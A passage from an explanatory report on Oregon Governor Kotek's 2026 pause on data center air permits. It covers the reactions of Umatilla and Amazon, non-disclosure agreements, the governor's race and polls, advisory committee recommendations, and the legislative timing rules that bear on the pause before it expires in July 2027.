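Amazon and local governments in Eastern and Central Oregon led the opposition to the permit pause. Environmental and rural groups wanted a longer halt, and polls taken before Kotek's letter suggest most voters favored some kind of ban. There is little evidence that the pause decided the governor's race. Both candidates had already supported a moratorium and campaigned mainly on other issues.

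### What Umatilla says it could lose

The Umatilla City Council declared its emergency on October 20, a week after the letter became public. Councilors hoped to persuade Kotek to reverse her decision, rally other communities with data centers or prepare for legal action, according to OPB. Three weeks later the city and Umatilla County went to court.

The city estimates that future projects would bring in $2.5 million a year in tax payments and $12 million in water infrastructure improvements. Megaw reported that developers would fund the water improvements, and that the city was counting on developers to help pay for property tax relief tied to a voter-approved bond for a police station. The estimates therefore depend on the assumption that the planned data centers would have gone ahead on time without the pause.

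The loss would be much smaller if the pause only delayed those projects. If they all started 265 days late, the city would miss about $1.8 million in tax payments but could still get its water improvements. If the effects lasted two years, as the city fears they could, it would miss $5 million. The $12 million is at risk mainly if developers cancel. Some of the water work may also be for the data centers themselves, in which case the city would need less of it if they weren't built.

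Although Umatilla declared an emergency, Megaw noted that the city faces no immediate budget shortfall, and its manager has said that bankruptcy is not a possibility (Udinmwen, 2026, *Oregon city declares state of emergency over data center ban*). The article's headline figure of $5 billion in threatened private funding is about four times the $1.2 billion in the court petition. The petition counts "additional" investment that is still under negotiation, so the larger figure may include projects that are further along.

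Umatilla also warned that the county and the local school, fire and hospital districts could get less revenue than they expected. The city's estimate does not include those possible losses.

Only three residents spoke about the declaration at the council meeting, and two had concerns about data centers. One of the two, Mary Cahill, wondered whether Umatilla had come to rely too much on the industry's money. The city's estimates give some support to both her worry and the case against the pause, since a city that budgets around new data centers stands to lose more when construction stops.

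### Amazon, the unions and other host communities

Amazon made the largest claims. Its vice president, Kellogg, said the pause would "eliminate thousands of construction jobs, hundreds of onsite operational jobs" and halt billions of dollars in planned investment, according to The Corvallis Advocate. The published statement does not list the projects or the number of years of work it covers.

"Eliminate" is a strong word for a pause due to end in July. Existing data centers can keep running, so the operational jobs are presumably ones Amazon planned to create. A delay can still cost construction workers wages, because few of them can wait nine months for a project to start. Amazon's figures also suggest that most of the jobs come from building data centers rather than running them, which helps explain why even a temporary halt worries the places that host them.

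Amazon has spent years building relationships in those places. In July 2023, one of its representatives emailed Kelly Doherty, who had been a Port of Morrow commissioner for less than a month, and offered to introduce her to two executives. Both made Amazon's case to legislators in September 2026, according to OPB's *Amazon, data centers and the race for Oregon governor* (2026). The company has also sponsored more events in Eastern Oregon, and in early October it pledged $1 billion as it tried to improve its image in the state.

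Construction unions were in a more awkward position. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers has been an outspoken supporter of data centers, and Kotek has received large contributions from trade unions like it, according to Willamette Week's *Drazan and Kotek Lob Data Center Attacks at Each Other* (2026). Daily Tidings' *Oregon Governor Backs Local Data Center Pauses* (2026) reports that trade unions were among those who argued against a ban in August, citing construction jobs. News reports on the October letter do not appear to include a statement from a construction union, a statewide business group or a federal official.

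Other communities east of the Cascades had made a similar case months earlier, when legislators were considering the pause on enterprise zone tax breaks. Alexandra Ring, a lobbyist for the League of Oregon Cities, told them Prineville, Hermiston and Redmond had used data centers to bring in hundreds of living-wage jobs, KTVZ reported. State Senator McLane, who represents several eastern counties, said data centers might be a nuisance in Washington County, west of Portland, but not in Crook, Morrow or Umatilla counties. They were discussing tax breaks, but their argument applies at least as well to the permit pause, since a company can build without a tax break but usually not without an air permit.

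Some local officials told OPB (2026) in July that the pollution was a risk worth bearing because their small towns' economies were growing for the first time in decades.

### The case for a longer halt

Hillsboro's city council, by contrast, unanimously adopted the 120-day data center moratorium of July 27 (Bartholomew, 2026, *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium*). The moratorium also covers battery storage sites (City of Hillsboro, 2026, *Land Use Moratorium Enacted on Data Centers & BESS Facilities*). Without an extension, it would have expired on November 24. OPB reported in October that city officials had embraced the push to slow and regulate data centers.

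A likely reason for the disagreement is that Hillsboro, Oregon's main technology hub, has other large employers and can more easily turn some projects away. The number of data centers does not explain it, because Hillsboro has as many campuses with air permits as the area around Boardman, Hermiston and Umatilla.

Woodburn, between Portland and Salem, passed its own moratorium in September. Its officials said the city might not have enough water for data centers, according to OPB's *Woodburn council passes moratorium on new data centers* (2026).

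Some governments in western Oregon stopped short of a moratorium. Washington County's commissioners declined to adopt a formal one, saying they already had "a de facto moratorium." They did agree to draft a resolution acknowledging residents' concerns. Beaverton passed a resolution supporting a ban but did not adopt one, and Tigard told its staff to drop the idea. A large data center seemed unlikely in either city, according to Daily Tidings' *Washington County Will Not Pause New Data Center Projects for Now*.

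Data centers also face opposition in the counties that depend most on the industry. On July 31, Oregon Rural Action said it would seek a moratorium on data center expansion around Umatilla and Morrow counties, News From The States reported. By October it was calling for a three-year halt across the state. A statewide coalition whose leaders include Sam Diaz, the executive director of 1000 Friends of Oregon, has the same goal. The coalition argues that three years would give policymakers time to study the industry and write careful legislation, according to *Fury over data centers drove progressives to flip Washington Co* (Brannan, 2026).

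Kotek's pause lasts about a quarter as long and does not affect existing data centers, so her order gave these groups less than they wanted.

### The non-disclosure agreements

On November 17, six days after the city and county filed their petition, Oregon Rural Action publicized the non-disclosure agreements that the city, the county and seven other local governments had signed with Amazon.

The effect of confidentiality agreements is clearest in a 2017 email to Hermiston's city manager, Byron Smith. In it, an Amazon representative declined to give the city wastewater data unless it signed one, according to OPB. Because cities rather than DEQ approve what data centers send to their sewers, a confidentiality agreement with a city could cover information that residents can't easily get elsewhere.

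"We have serious questions about how much water data centers are using," Becky Davison, a Hermiston resident, said in the group's press release. She accused Amazon of using the agreements to hide the answers.

The agreements make it harder for anyone outside the negotiations to check claims about lost investment, and they make the two local governments less credible as independent judges of what the industry is worth to their residents. They do not prove that the governments' estimates are wrong or that officials acted improperly. Companies often ask for confidentiality while they negotiate over land and utilities.

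Amazon has committed to stop using non-disclosure agreements, OPB reported. That may not release much information soon. If Umatilla ended an agreement in December 2026, the confidentiality terms would still bind Umatilla for five years, until December 2031, unless Amazon agreed to waive them.

### How data centers entered the governor's race

By late August, the backlash had become an issue for voters in both parties, according to OPB's *Data centers emerge as new flashpoint between Kotek, Drazan* (2026). In a 30-second online ad launched on September 2, Drazan said Kotek had "rolled out the red carpet for data centers" with more than a billion dollars in tax breaks while raising taxes on everyone else. That total must cover several years, since estimates of the tax breaks for 2026 are around $450 million. Drazan's campaign also pointed to votes from 2012 and 2015, when Kotek was a state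 representative.

The Democratic Party of Oregon replied the same day by calling her "Data Center Drazan". Its best evidence was her 2025 vote against the POWER Act. Drazan also opposed what she called "arbitrary" local moratoriums, although she said communities should not have to accept data centers they did not want.

Both candidates had records that were easy to attack. Willamette Week pointed out that Kotek had courted businesses and building trades unions that liked data centers, while Drazan belonged to a party that usually favors tax breaks and large construction projects.

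Within a week of the ad, the two candidates had both announced their support for a moratorium, hours apart, according to OPB's *Why data centers are suddenly in the middle of Oregon governor's race* (2026). After that, they mostly argued about who should have acted sooner.

Kotek's letter to DEQ should have helped her in that argument, but she did not announce it before the final debate on October 13. She may have wanted to avoid a fight with the unions that supported her, or questions about why she now had a power that her office had said the state lacked. Or she may have seen the letter as a routine reply to the agency. Kotek has not said why, and for more than two months she had declined the Oregon Capital Chronicle's requests to discuss data centers.

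Kotek's silence is some evidence that the pause was not mainly a campaign move, because a candidate who wanted credit for it would probably have mentioned it. The evidence is not strong, because she could reasonably have expected the news to come out before the election. It did so three weeks before election day, around the time Oregonians were due to get their ballots.

### What the polls measured

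The regional polling firm DHM Research asked Oregonians about data centers at least twice in 2026. It paid for the first poll itself, according to OPB (2026), and OPB commissioned the second.

| | DHM's own poll | OPB's poll |
|---|---|---|
| When | July 23–28 | September |
| Who answered | 600 registered voters | 915 likely voters |
| Margin of error | 4 points | 3.24 points |
| Support for a ban or moratorium | About two-thirds | Nearly two-thirds |
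| Another result | 71% had negative feelings about data centers | More than 70% opposed one near their home |

The second poll's sample size and margin of error come from OPB's September 30 report on the governor's race (OPB, 2026). The data center results, published two weeks later, are probably from the same survey, since OPB had said it would use the poll for more stories.

Most Oregon voters very likely favored some kind of halt, since the poll results are far outside the margins of error. It is less clear which kind they favored, because the news reports paraphrase the questions. Daily Tidings wrote that two-thirds of voters in the summer poll wanted a statewide moratorium, while Brannan wrote that 66% wanted cities to ban construction. OPB described its own result as support for a "temporary ban". Those are different policies, and a voter could support a city's right to refuse data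 centers without wanting the state to stop them in Umatilla.

Both polls also came before October 9, so they can't show what voters thought of the permit pause itself, or whether they minded that the governor had ordered it by letter without a vote in the Legislature.

### Did the issue change the result?

Kotek won on November 3. She led 51.8% to 45.5% in early returns (VanderHart and Dake, 2026, *Oregon Gov. Tina Kotek projected to win re-election*). Drazan conceded three days later (VanderHart, 2026, *'I'm back to work'*).

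In OPB's September poll, Drazan had led by 47% to 46% when undecided voters who leaned toward a candidate were included. The permit pause became public between that poll and the election, so it could have contributed to Kotek's gain. But Kotek's share in the early returns was almost 6 points higher than in the poll, while Drazan's was only 1.5 points lower, so most of the change could have come from the 5% of voters who were still undecided in September.

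Party loyalty is a simpler explanation for why those voters chose Kotek. John Horvick of DHM Research told Willamette Week in early September that Oregon voters may consider the other party in the summer but return to their own by election day. Democrats have won every governor's race in the state since 1982, and they did well nationally on November 3. Kotek had spent much of the $22 million she raised on ads linking Drazan to President Donald Trump, according to North Peninsula Review's *Kotek defeats Drazan, wins second term* (2026).

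Coverage of the election result also emphasized other issues. The Associated Press' *Democrat Tina Kotek wins reelection for governor in Oregon* (2026) lists homelessness, mental health and education as her campaign issues. Drazan focused on housing, mental health and education. OPB's poll found that voters were most worried about costs, taxes, homelessness and poor leadership. Horvick thought Drazan's ad tried to connect data centers to affordability, which mattered more to voters.

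Both candidates wanted a moratorium, so even voters who cared only about data centers had no obvious choice. Kotek's support for one may have prevented a loss by keeping Drazan from using the issue against her. That can't be confirmed from the result, because nobody knows how the race would have gone if she had kept her earlier position. An exit poll asking about data centers would help, but the published accounts of the race don't cite one. Comparing Kotek's county results with those from 2022 would be less useful, because a well-known independent, Betsy Johnson, also ran that year.

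The local races in Washington County, which includes Hillsboro, are better evidence that data centers can influence votes. Candidates who promised to rein in the industry won several races there, some against well-established opponents. One of the winners, Democrat Myrna Muñoz, will represent Hillsboro in the state Senate. Brannan attributes the victories largely to anger over data centers and the tax breaks they receive.

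That explanation is plausible, because the candidates made data centers central to their campaigns. But it relies heavily on what the winners and their allies say, and they have an interest in claiming a mandate. All five winners Brannan interviewed also planned to address the cost of living, and many saw the two issues as connected. Like Kotek, they ran in a year when voters were turning against Republicans nationally.

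## Have legislators moved to codify, limit or reverse the pause?

Legislators have drafted many data center bills for 2027, but as of December 6, 2026, no news outlet had reported a vote to codify, limit or reverse the permit pause. A small group of Democrats wants a three-year statewide moratorium, which would write the pause into law and make it much longer. Other lawmakers would rather regulate data centers and let construction continue. Kotek has promised her own bill, but by late November she had not released its details.

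The House Interim Climate, Energy, and Environment Committee held a packed hearing on data centers on September 8, Lookout Eugene-Springfield reported. Members heard about tax breaks, energy, water and how state agencies oversee the industry. The hearing took place a month before Kotek wrote to DEQ, so members could not have discussed the permit pause.

### What the Legislature had already passed

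The Legislature had passed two main laws on data centers before Kotek sent her letter. Both deal with the industry's costs and tax breaks, not its pollution permits.

The POWER Act of 2025 (House Bill 3546) creates a separate class for data centers, cryptocurrency miners and other industrial customers that use more than 20 megawatts of electricity. These customers must also sign 10-year contracts, according to OPB's *Oregon Legislature passes 'POWER Act,' targeting industrial energy users like data centers* (2025). The contracts commit them to paying a minimum amount for electricity and covering the cost of new transmission. Without that minimum, if a data center used less power than expected, other customers could have to pay for the equipment the utility built for it.

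Representative Pam Marsh, a chief sponsor of the act, said in a release from the Oregon Legislature that the cost of serving some large users was "spilling on to other ratepayers". The act lets the data center industry keep growing as long as it covers its own costs.

House Bill 4084 of 2026 began as Kotek's plan to expand the tax breaks in enterprise zones. In late February she said she would not support safeguards to keep data centers from getting them. OPB (2026) reported that a budget subcommittee voted to exclude data centers anyway on March 2. The Legislature passed the bill by a wide margin that week, according to Oregon Today News' *Oregon Legislature approves one-year moratorium on key data center tax break* (2026), and it took effect on June 5.

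Despite the exclusion, companies keep any tax breaks that local governments had already approved, even for data centers they have not finished building. New projects can still apply to the Strategic Investment Program, a separate property tax incentive, as Davis Wright Tremaine noted.

The exclusion also has little effect in eastern Oregon. Portland Tribune's *Oregon would temporarily bar expanded tax benefits for data centers* (2026) reported that it would apply almost entirely west of the Cascades. Rural counties to the east use a different kind of enterprise zone, which can exempt a data center from property tax for up to 15 years. The legislators' pause spared Umatilla and Morrow counties from most of its effects, but Kotek's letter seven months later imposed a statewide pause that hit both counties hard.

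Representative Nancy Nathanson, who proposed the exclusion, described it as a pause until legislators could work out better solutions in the long 2027 session. Kotek gave much the same reason for stopping the permits.

The state could cite HB 4084 as evidence that the Legislature also wanted to slow the industry down before 2027. The opposite reading seems at least as natural, since legislators considered the industry's growth, paused one tax break in part of the state and left the permitting laws alone.

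They also turned down a broader proposal from Senator Jeff Golden, an Ashland Democrat, who tried in March to exclude data centers from all of Oregon's property tax incentives. In August, he told Baumhardt that it was "a mild proposal that was treated as radical six months ago". By November, legislators seemed to agree widely on ending the tax breaks.

### The three-year moratorium

Golden is also one of four legislators who said in August that they would propose a three-year moratorium in 2027. The others are Senator Courtney Neron Misslin of Wilsonville and Representatives Lesly Muñoz of Woodburn and Farrah Chaichi of Beaverton. Two Democratic candidates, Tammy Carpenter and Lesly Muñoz's sister Myrna, joined them, and both won seats in November.

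The Oregon Working Families Party, the Democratic Socialists of America, conservation groups and some farm owners support the idea. The groups behind the September rally at the Capitol called their version the Responsible Data Center Development Act.

The moratorium would do the most to codify the permit pause. It would give the pause a basis in statute, which Kotek's letter may lack, and could also stop work that the letter allows, such as local land-use approvals. If the moratorium began when the pause is due to end, it would last until July 2030.

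Its exact scope is unclear. Baumhardt's headline refers to "new large data centers", but the article gives no size threshold or exemptions. Food & Water Watch's *Hundreds of Oregonians Rally to Demand Data Center Moratorium* (2026) describes a halt to "new and expanding large-scale data centers". Including expansions would matter a great deal because companies like Amazon often add to existing sites.

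Sponsors of the proposed Oregon moratorium could borrow the POWER Act's threshold, which covers data centers above 20 megawatts. The New York Legislature used almost the same threshold in its one-year moratorium bill. Data centers below the threshold would be exempt from Oregon's moratorium but still subject to the permit pause, which has no reported size limit.

Supporters say the state needs time to study data centers before it approves more of them. *Take Action*, from the environmental group Columbia Riverkeeper, offers a letter asking legislators for a halt while Oregon assesses the burden that new ones would bring. Emily Waldron of the Data Center Defiance Coalition said at the rally that rural communities have not been able to update their codes to deal with the industry, and that "only the state can give us enough time."

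This argument has some merit. Local moratoriums are short and take work to extend, so a small county with few planners might struggle to rewrite its code in time. But a shorter state moratorium, or state help with planning, might also solve the problem.

Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition, an industry trade group, objected that a moratorium would signal to data centers and other businesses that Oregon is "closed for business", according to the News Register's *Lawmakers propose moratorium on large data centers in Oregon* (2026).

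The Portland Focal reported that some skeptics of data centers have said privately that a three-year moratorium could push projects into states where data centers can run on coal and natural gas. They argue that this would be worse for the climate and that Oregon would lose its say in how the industry develops.

The climate argument depends on where the projects would go. Moving a data center to a state that burns a lot of coal would probably increase emissions, but moving it across the Columbia River to Washington might not. The argument also doesn't apply to complaints about nitrate, farmland or diesel exhaust, which affect the people who live near a data center wherever it is.

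The Portland Focal concluded that the moratorium "appears to have little traction". This judgment relies partly on private comments, but the public evidence also supports it. Even if all six supporters named in the August announcement serve in 2027, they will hold only 6 of the Legislature's 90 seats. More members may support the moratorium, since several candidates campaigned on it, and Brannan found that it was the main state-level goal of the Washington County winners.

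Carpenter says the moratorium is "what thousands and thousands of community members across Oregon are asking for". Polls show broad support for some kind of halt, but don't show that voters want a three-year one.

Kotek has left open the possibility of a shorter pause. At the rally, she said she would support a pause until the state could be sure that new data centers were built "on our terms". A law with strict enough rules could meet that condition within months.

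### What the Advisory Committee was asked to do

A recommendation from the seven-member Advisory Committee could have given the moratorium more weight, but Kotek had not asked the committee to consider one. State of Oregon's *Data Center Advisory Committee Charge* (2026) directed members to develop "a comprehensive regulatory framework to strategically pursue economic development opportunities" and to look after utility costs and the environment. The charge therefore presupposed that the industry would keep growing.

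In August, Margaret Hoffmann, one of the committee's two chairs, explained why it would not recommend a moratorium. "That was not our charge," she said, according to Newsberg. The lack of a recommendation is therefore weak evidence against a moratorium.

The members held seven formal meetings between February 27 and August 4 on jobs, water, land use, energy and other subjects. They also heard more than nine hours of public comment at listening sessions. By August they seemed fairly convinced that data centers had helped rural economies. Prineville's city manager, Steve Forrester, told them that unemployment there was 20% after timber mills closed in the 1990s but fell to 6% after Facebook's data centers began arriving in 2010.

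Some of that improvement probably had other causes. Unemployment was high across the country in 2010 and fell for most of the following decade, including in places without data centers. Comparing Prineville with similar mill towns would give a better idea of how much Facebook contributed.

The members were less worried about water. In August they dismissed the industry's water use as a non-issue because many data centers recirculate their water and, on average, they use much less than large irrigated farms. But a data center that uses less water than a farm can still strain a small city's supply, and the members did not discuss The Dalles, where Google uses nearly 40% of the city's water, or the polluted groundwater in northeast Oregon.

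Energy seemed to concern them most. They discussed requiring developers to build large batteries or clean power plants that could serve nearby communities as well as their own data centers. They also wanted better information about the industry, including the terms of its tax deals.

### How the recommendations changed and slipped

Kotek originally wanted the committee's report by October, according to the Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Convenes Statewide Data Center Advisory Committee*. A draft due in mid-September was supposed to analyze the costs and benefits of data centers in Oregon. Shortly before the deadline, Kotek told the members to summarize what they had learned instead, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *Key Oregon Data Center Report Raises More Questions than Answers* (2026).

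The committee's preliminary report, released on September 10, had by that account more considerations than conclusions. Baumhardt (2026), in *Governor's data center committee raises concerns about tax breaks, water use*, reported that members had raised concerns about both subjects, though in August they had shown little concern about water.

The committee then had until the end of the year to finish. When reporters asked about the new schedule, Kotek's spokesman, Luke Harkins, said she had always wanted the state to "get this right". Because of the delay, neither Kotek nor Drazan had to respond to final recommendations before the election.

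The committee's recommendations were out by December 2. It wants Oregon to halve property tax breaks for data centers, ban nondisclosure agreements, and require clean energy and detailed water reporting. A new state office would oversee the industry, according to Focal News' *Oregon Data Center Task Force Urges 50% Tax Break Cut* (2026). Two days later, Focal News' *Oregon Data Center Advisers Urge End to Secrecy* (2026) reported that the committee also wants to protect prime farmland. *State Advisers Urge Oregon to Cut Data Center Tax Breaks in Half* (McNamara, 2026) also reported the tax and secrecy proposals.

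The recommendations weaken one of Kotek's reasons for the permit pause. In October she said she needed time to study the committee's advice. She now has it, and studying it will not take the roughly seven months left in the pause. The case for continuing the pause therefore depends increasingly on her other reason, giving the 2027 Legislature time to act.

### The bills that would regulate data centers

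More than a dozen legislators, mostly Democrats, had drafted or backed data center plans by late November without waiting for the committee. Representative Willy Chotzen, a Portland Democrat, is coordinating the proposals in the House. He said voters "want us to take bold action", according to Focal News' *Oregon Lawmakers Drown Data Center Debate* (2026).

The legislators' proposals overlap with the committee's, but go further on taxes.

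| Subject | Legislators' proposals, November 2026 | Advisory Committee, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Property tax breaks | End them for data centers | Cut them by half |
| Nondisclosure agreements | Ban them between data centers and local governments, at least while projects are in planning | Ban them |
| Water | Require data centers to disclose their use | Require detailed reporting |
| Electricity | Require disclosure and a shift to clean energy | Require 100% clean energy |

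Ending or halving the tax breaks would probably raise less at first than the $450 million annual figure suggests. Focal News reports that operators have already secured billions of dollars in future exemptions. HB 4084 let companies keep the tax breaks they had secured, and a 2027 law might do the same. The added revenue would then grow slowly as existing tax breaks expired and new data centers paid more tax.

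Some legislators also want to tax data centers' equipment purchases, energy use or water use. An equipment tax would be a significant change in a state with no sales tax, because servers are one of the industry's largest expenses and operators replace them regularly. Representative Lamar Wise, another Portland Democrat, said the state should "tax the crap out of data centers". Another proposal would expand a program that uses fees from data centers to support home efficiency and rooftop solar.

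Legislators may find it easiest to agree on requiring data centers to disclose their power and water use. The industry long resisted publishing those figures but has signaled that it can accept such a rule, The Portland Focal reported. A ban on nondisclosure agreements might be harder to write, because legislators would have to decide whether it covers agreements that cities and counties have already signed and whether companies can keep some information private while they negotiate over land.

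Focal News reports that data centers use about a quarter of Oregon's electricity, so a clean energy rule would affect a large share of it. Oregon already requires its two largest private utilities to supply electricity without greenhouse gas emissions by 2040. That law does not cover the consumer-owned utilities that serve much of eastern Oregon, so a new rule could have the most effect there.

The proposal on backup power is the most closely connected to the permit pause. Some legislators want data centers to replace diesel generators with long-duration batteries. A new data center without diesel engines might not need an air permit, so DEQ would have much less to decide.

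The batteries would have to be far larger than the ones operators use today. A data center drawing 100 megawatts needs about 17 megawatt-hours to run for 10 minutes while its generators start. It would need 800 megawatt-hours to get through an eight-hour blackout on batteries alone. A mandate could therefore stop some projects as effectively as the pause does, unless legislators phased it in or allowed cleaner generators instead.

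The other proposals, such as ending tax breaks and secret agreements, would not by themselves change the standards DEQ had in October for air and wastewater permits. If the Legislature passed only those, Kotek could lift the pause because lawmakers had acted, but DEQ would judge Amazon's Boardman application much as it would have before she wrote to Feldon.

### Kotek's promised bill

Kotek began planning legislation before she stopped the permits. In August she told the television station KOIN that she would introduce a bill on data centers' energy use, water consumption and labor standards. According to OPB, Harkins later told the Oregon Capital Chronicle that these were "only a few areas" and that more would follow once the committee finished its work.

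The Portland Focal reported that by late November the promised bill covered water, transparency, energy use and sources of electricity. Kotek's policy staff had met virtually with legislators earlier that month but had given them no specifics about what she would introduce. She also had not taken a position on any of the legislators' proposals.

The Portland Focal does not mention a moratorium in its description of her bill, though she said in September that she wanted the Legislature to pass one. She may intend to add it, support someone else's bill or treat the permit pause as enough until new rules are ready. A moratorium would extend the halt, while new requirements could be her reason to end it.

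Kotek wants legislators to pass reforms within the first 60 days of the session, but some expect the work to take much longer. A tight schedule favors proposals that already have wide support, such as disclosure and ending tax breaks, so legislators could agree on those first and leave generators and water supply until later. But those two subjects are the closest to what DEQ regulates, so a quick law might not resolve the concerns about pollution.

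Legislators may also lack some of the information they need. Chris Allanach, who leads the nonpartisan Legislative Revenue Office, told them in September that the state had far more research to do before it could speak authoritatively about taxes and data centers.

### Who might limit or reverse it

The proposals on taxes, disclosure and energy would not end the permit pause early or exempt anyone from it. But the Portland Focal counted more than a dozen legislators with plans to rein in the industry, and that count may not include someone preparing a bill to lift the pause.

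A Republican from eastern Oregon would be a natural sponsor for a bill to limit or reverse the pause. Senator McLane argued during the debate over tax breaks that data centers were not a nuisance in the counties that depend on them. But Republicans are divided, since Drazan endorsed a moratorium during the governor's race.

Legislators could use HB 4084 as a model for limiting the pause without ending it. They could again treat eastern Oregon differently, perhaps by letting DEQ issue permits in counties that want data centers. That would resolve Umatilla's main complaint, but it would exempt the area where Amazon has most of its generators and where residents are most worried about nitrate in their groundwater. Legislators could also exempt projects with strong pollution controls, which would reward developers for using the cleaner generators that DEQ has been trying to encourage.

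The industry will probably resist the stricter bills. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon and Google, ran ads in the fall about its economic contribution and commitment to sustainability. The permit pause expires on July 1 if nobody acts, so opponents of a longer halt can win by blocking a bill, unless Kotek extends the pause herself.

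## What would a law need to do before the pause ends on July 1, 2027?

A data center law can replace Kotek's letter without a gap only if it has an emergency clause, which lets a law take effect immediately instead of months later. Without one, even a bill that legislators pass in March would almost certainly take effect after July 1. Democrats will have enough votes to pass a law with this clause on their own. Opponents are far short of the votes to override a Kotek veto and end the pause early.

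### The session calendar

According to the Oregon Legislature, regular sessions in odd-numbered years open on the Tuesday after Martin Luther King Jr. Day, which is January 19 in 2027. The session can last 160 calendar days, according to Ballotpedia's *Dates of 2026 state legislative sessions*, so it must end by June 27, four days before the pause ends.

Legislators can extend a session by five days at a time, but each extension takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. They can also finish early, as they did in 2025, when they adjourned two days before the limit. That session ran from January 21 to June 27, according to the Oregon Legislature's *2025 Legislative Session Overview*.

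Kotek wants data center reforms within the first 60 days of the session, by March 19. Legislators can file bills before the session opens, under deadlines they set in a March 2026 resolution (LegiScan's *OR SCR209* (2026)). A short bill on the pause could therefore be ready for a hearing in the first week.

### When a new law takes effect

An Oregon act takes effect on January 1 of the year after it passes unless it sets another date, under the statute in Justia's *Effective date for Act of Legislative Assembly* (2015). A bill passed in 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028. Legislators can choose an earlier date, but under Article IV, section 28 of the state constitution, it must be at least 90 days after the session ends unless the act declares an emergency.

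The 90 days run from the end of the session, so passing a bill early doesn't by itself make it take effect sooner. If the session ends on June 27, a bill without an emergency clause can take effect on September 26 at the earliest. The 2025 session also ended on June 27, and the Oregon Legislature's *Senate and House Bills Enacted* lists many acts that took effect that September 26. To have an ordinary law in force by July 1, legislators would have to adjourn by April 1, the 73rd day of the session, which is very unlikely because they also have a two-year budget to pass.

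An emergency clause removes the wait before a law takes effect, and legislators do not have to prove that an emergency exists. The Oregon Supreme Court held in 1903 that judges could not review the Legislature's decision to declare an emergency, as it recounted in *Multnomah County v. Mittleman* (1976).

A bill with an emergency clause usually takes effect when the governor signs it. The governor has five weekdays to sign or veto a bill during the session and 30 weekdays after adjournment. Kotek could therefore have until August 6 to act on a bill that passes in the last week of the session. Some Senate bills from 2025 took effect on July 17 or July 24, weeks after the session ended.

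These are the dates if the session runs its full length:

| Bill passes | Emergency clause | Takes effect | Gap after July 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 19 (day 60) | Yes | Around late March | None |
| March 19 (day 60) | No | September 26, or January 1, 2028 by default | 87 or 184 days |
| June 27 (day 160) | Yes | When Kotek signs it, or by August 6 | None if she signs by June 30, otherwise up to 36 days |
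| June 27 (day 160) | No | September 26, or January 1, 2028 by default | 87 or 184 days |

During a gap, DEQ could open public comment on its finished draft permits and decide on them under the old standards. A comment period usually takes about a month, and a hearing can add to that, so a 36-day gap might end before DEQ approved anything. An 87-day gap would leave time for some decisions, and Amazon's Boardman permit would probably be among the first. The new law could cover applications still pending when it took effect, but revoking a permit DEQ had already issued would be much harder.

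Kotek could try to cover the gap by extending her letter until the new law took effect. That would be easier to defend than the original pause because legislators would already have passed the law, but DEQ would still be withholding permits based on a law not yet in force.

### Why tax provisions would slow a bill down

The constitution also bars the Legislature from declaring "an emergency in any act regulating taxation or exemption," according to the text published by the Oregon Legislature. This restriction matters a great deal for data centers. Voters first adopted it in 1910, after critics warned that legislators would use emergency clauses to keep laws away from a public vote.

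Ending tax breaks is the data center proposal with the widest support among legislators. If they put it in the same bill as a moratorium, the bill could not lawfully have an emergency clause, and the moratorium, like the tax change, would have to wait until at least September 26. The Oregon Attorney General's *Opinion No. 65-35* (1965) read the ban on such clauses broadly, as covering any measure "affecting taxation or exemption". HB 4084's effective date of June 5, 2026, which Daily Tidings reported, was the 91st day after legislators adjourned.

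The simplest solution is to pass two bills, as legislators did in the 2025 special session on transportation. House Bill 3991 raised revenue, had no emergency clause and was due to take effect on December 31. House Bill 3992, on state financial administration, had an emergency clause and took effect on November 7, according to Plural Policy.

Voters later rejected the transportation funding law, according to OPB's *Julie Fahey is out as Oregon House speaker* (2026). Opponents could also force a referendum on a data center law if it lacked an emergency clause. Under Ballotpedia's text of *Article IV, Oregon Constitution*, they would need signatures equal to 4% of the votes cast in the last governor's race. They would have until September 25, 90 days after the session ends, to collect them.

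A successful referendum petition puts the law on hold until the next general election, in November 2028, unless legislators set an earlier date. If a three-year moratorium was meant to start in July 2027, opponents could block it for 16 of its 36 months even if voters then approved it. The polls suggest that voters would probably support a halt, but a company that wants to build could consider a 16-month delay well worth the cost of a petition. An emergency clause prevents this by letting the law take effect sooner than 90 days after the session, which exempts it from referendum petitions.

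### The votes on each side

Democrats will hold 39 of the 60 House seats, OPB reported on November 20. The day after the election, they were on track for 19 of the 30 Senate seats, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *Here's the Latest Statewide Election Results and What They Mean* (2026). If those numbers hold, the thresholds compare with the party totals as follows.

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
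| Ordinary bill (majority of all members) | 31 | 16 |
| Bill that raises revenue (three-fifths of all members) | 36 | 18 |
| Veto override (two-thirds of members present, at full attendance) | 40 | 20 |
| Quorum (two-thirds of all members) | 40 | 20 |
| Democrats | 39 | 19 |
| Republicans | 21 | 11 |

A moratorium or a set of permit conditions would be an ordinary bill, and an emergency clause would not raise the number of votes it needs. Democrats could lose the votes of eight of their House members and three of their senators and still pass it without Republicans.

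Democrats have fewer votes to spare on taxes. Their three-fifths majorities let them pass new taxes without any Republican votes, according to OPB's *Oregon Democrats appear on track to expand supermajority in Legislature* (2026), but only if no more than one Democratic senator defects. Whether a bill raises revenue, and so needs a three-fifths vote, is sometimes disputed. In *Xcaliber Int. LTD, LLC v. State of Oregon* (Joyce, 2026), the Court of Appeals reversed a trial judge who had agreed with a tobacco company that a 2023 law needed a three-fifths vote. A bill that ends a tax break might not need three-fifths but still be unable to carry an emergency clause, because the ban on those clauses covers any act "regulating" taxation.

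Agreement among Democrats matters more than the size of their majority. The proposed three-year moratorium will start with fewer known supporters than it had in August. Senator Jeff Golden, one of its sponsors, is leaving the Senate, so at most five of the six people who announced it will have seats.

Much will depend on Ben Bowman of Tigard, whom House Democrats nominated to replace Julie Fahey as speaker. According to OPB, House speakers have broad authority over which bills survive. Bowman won the nomination partly by promising to unite the party. Some Democrats had blamed Fahey for the 2025 transportation bill, which leaders unveiled with only weeks left in the session and could not pass. If leaders delay a data center bill until June, it could also fail to pass.

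Republicans could also try to block a bill by walking out to deny a chamber the quorum it needs. Democrats are one member short of a quorum in each chamber, so a walkout would work only if every Republican in that chamber joined it. In 2020 the House lacked a quorum for 10 days, which the Oregon Legislature says "functionally ended the work" of that session. Since 2022 the state constitution has barred members with 10 or more unexcused absences from serving the following term. A walkout in the last few days of the session could avoid that penalty and still block a late bill, which gives the bill's supporters another reason to act by March.

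### Could legislators end the pause early?

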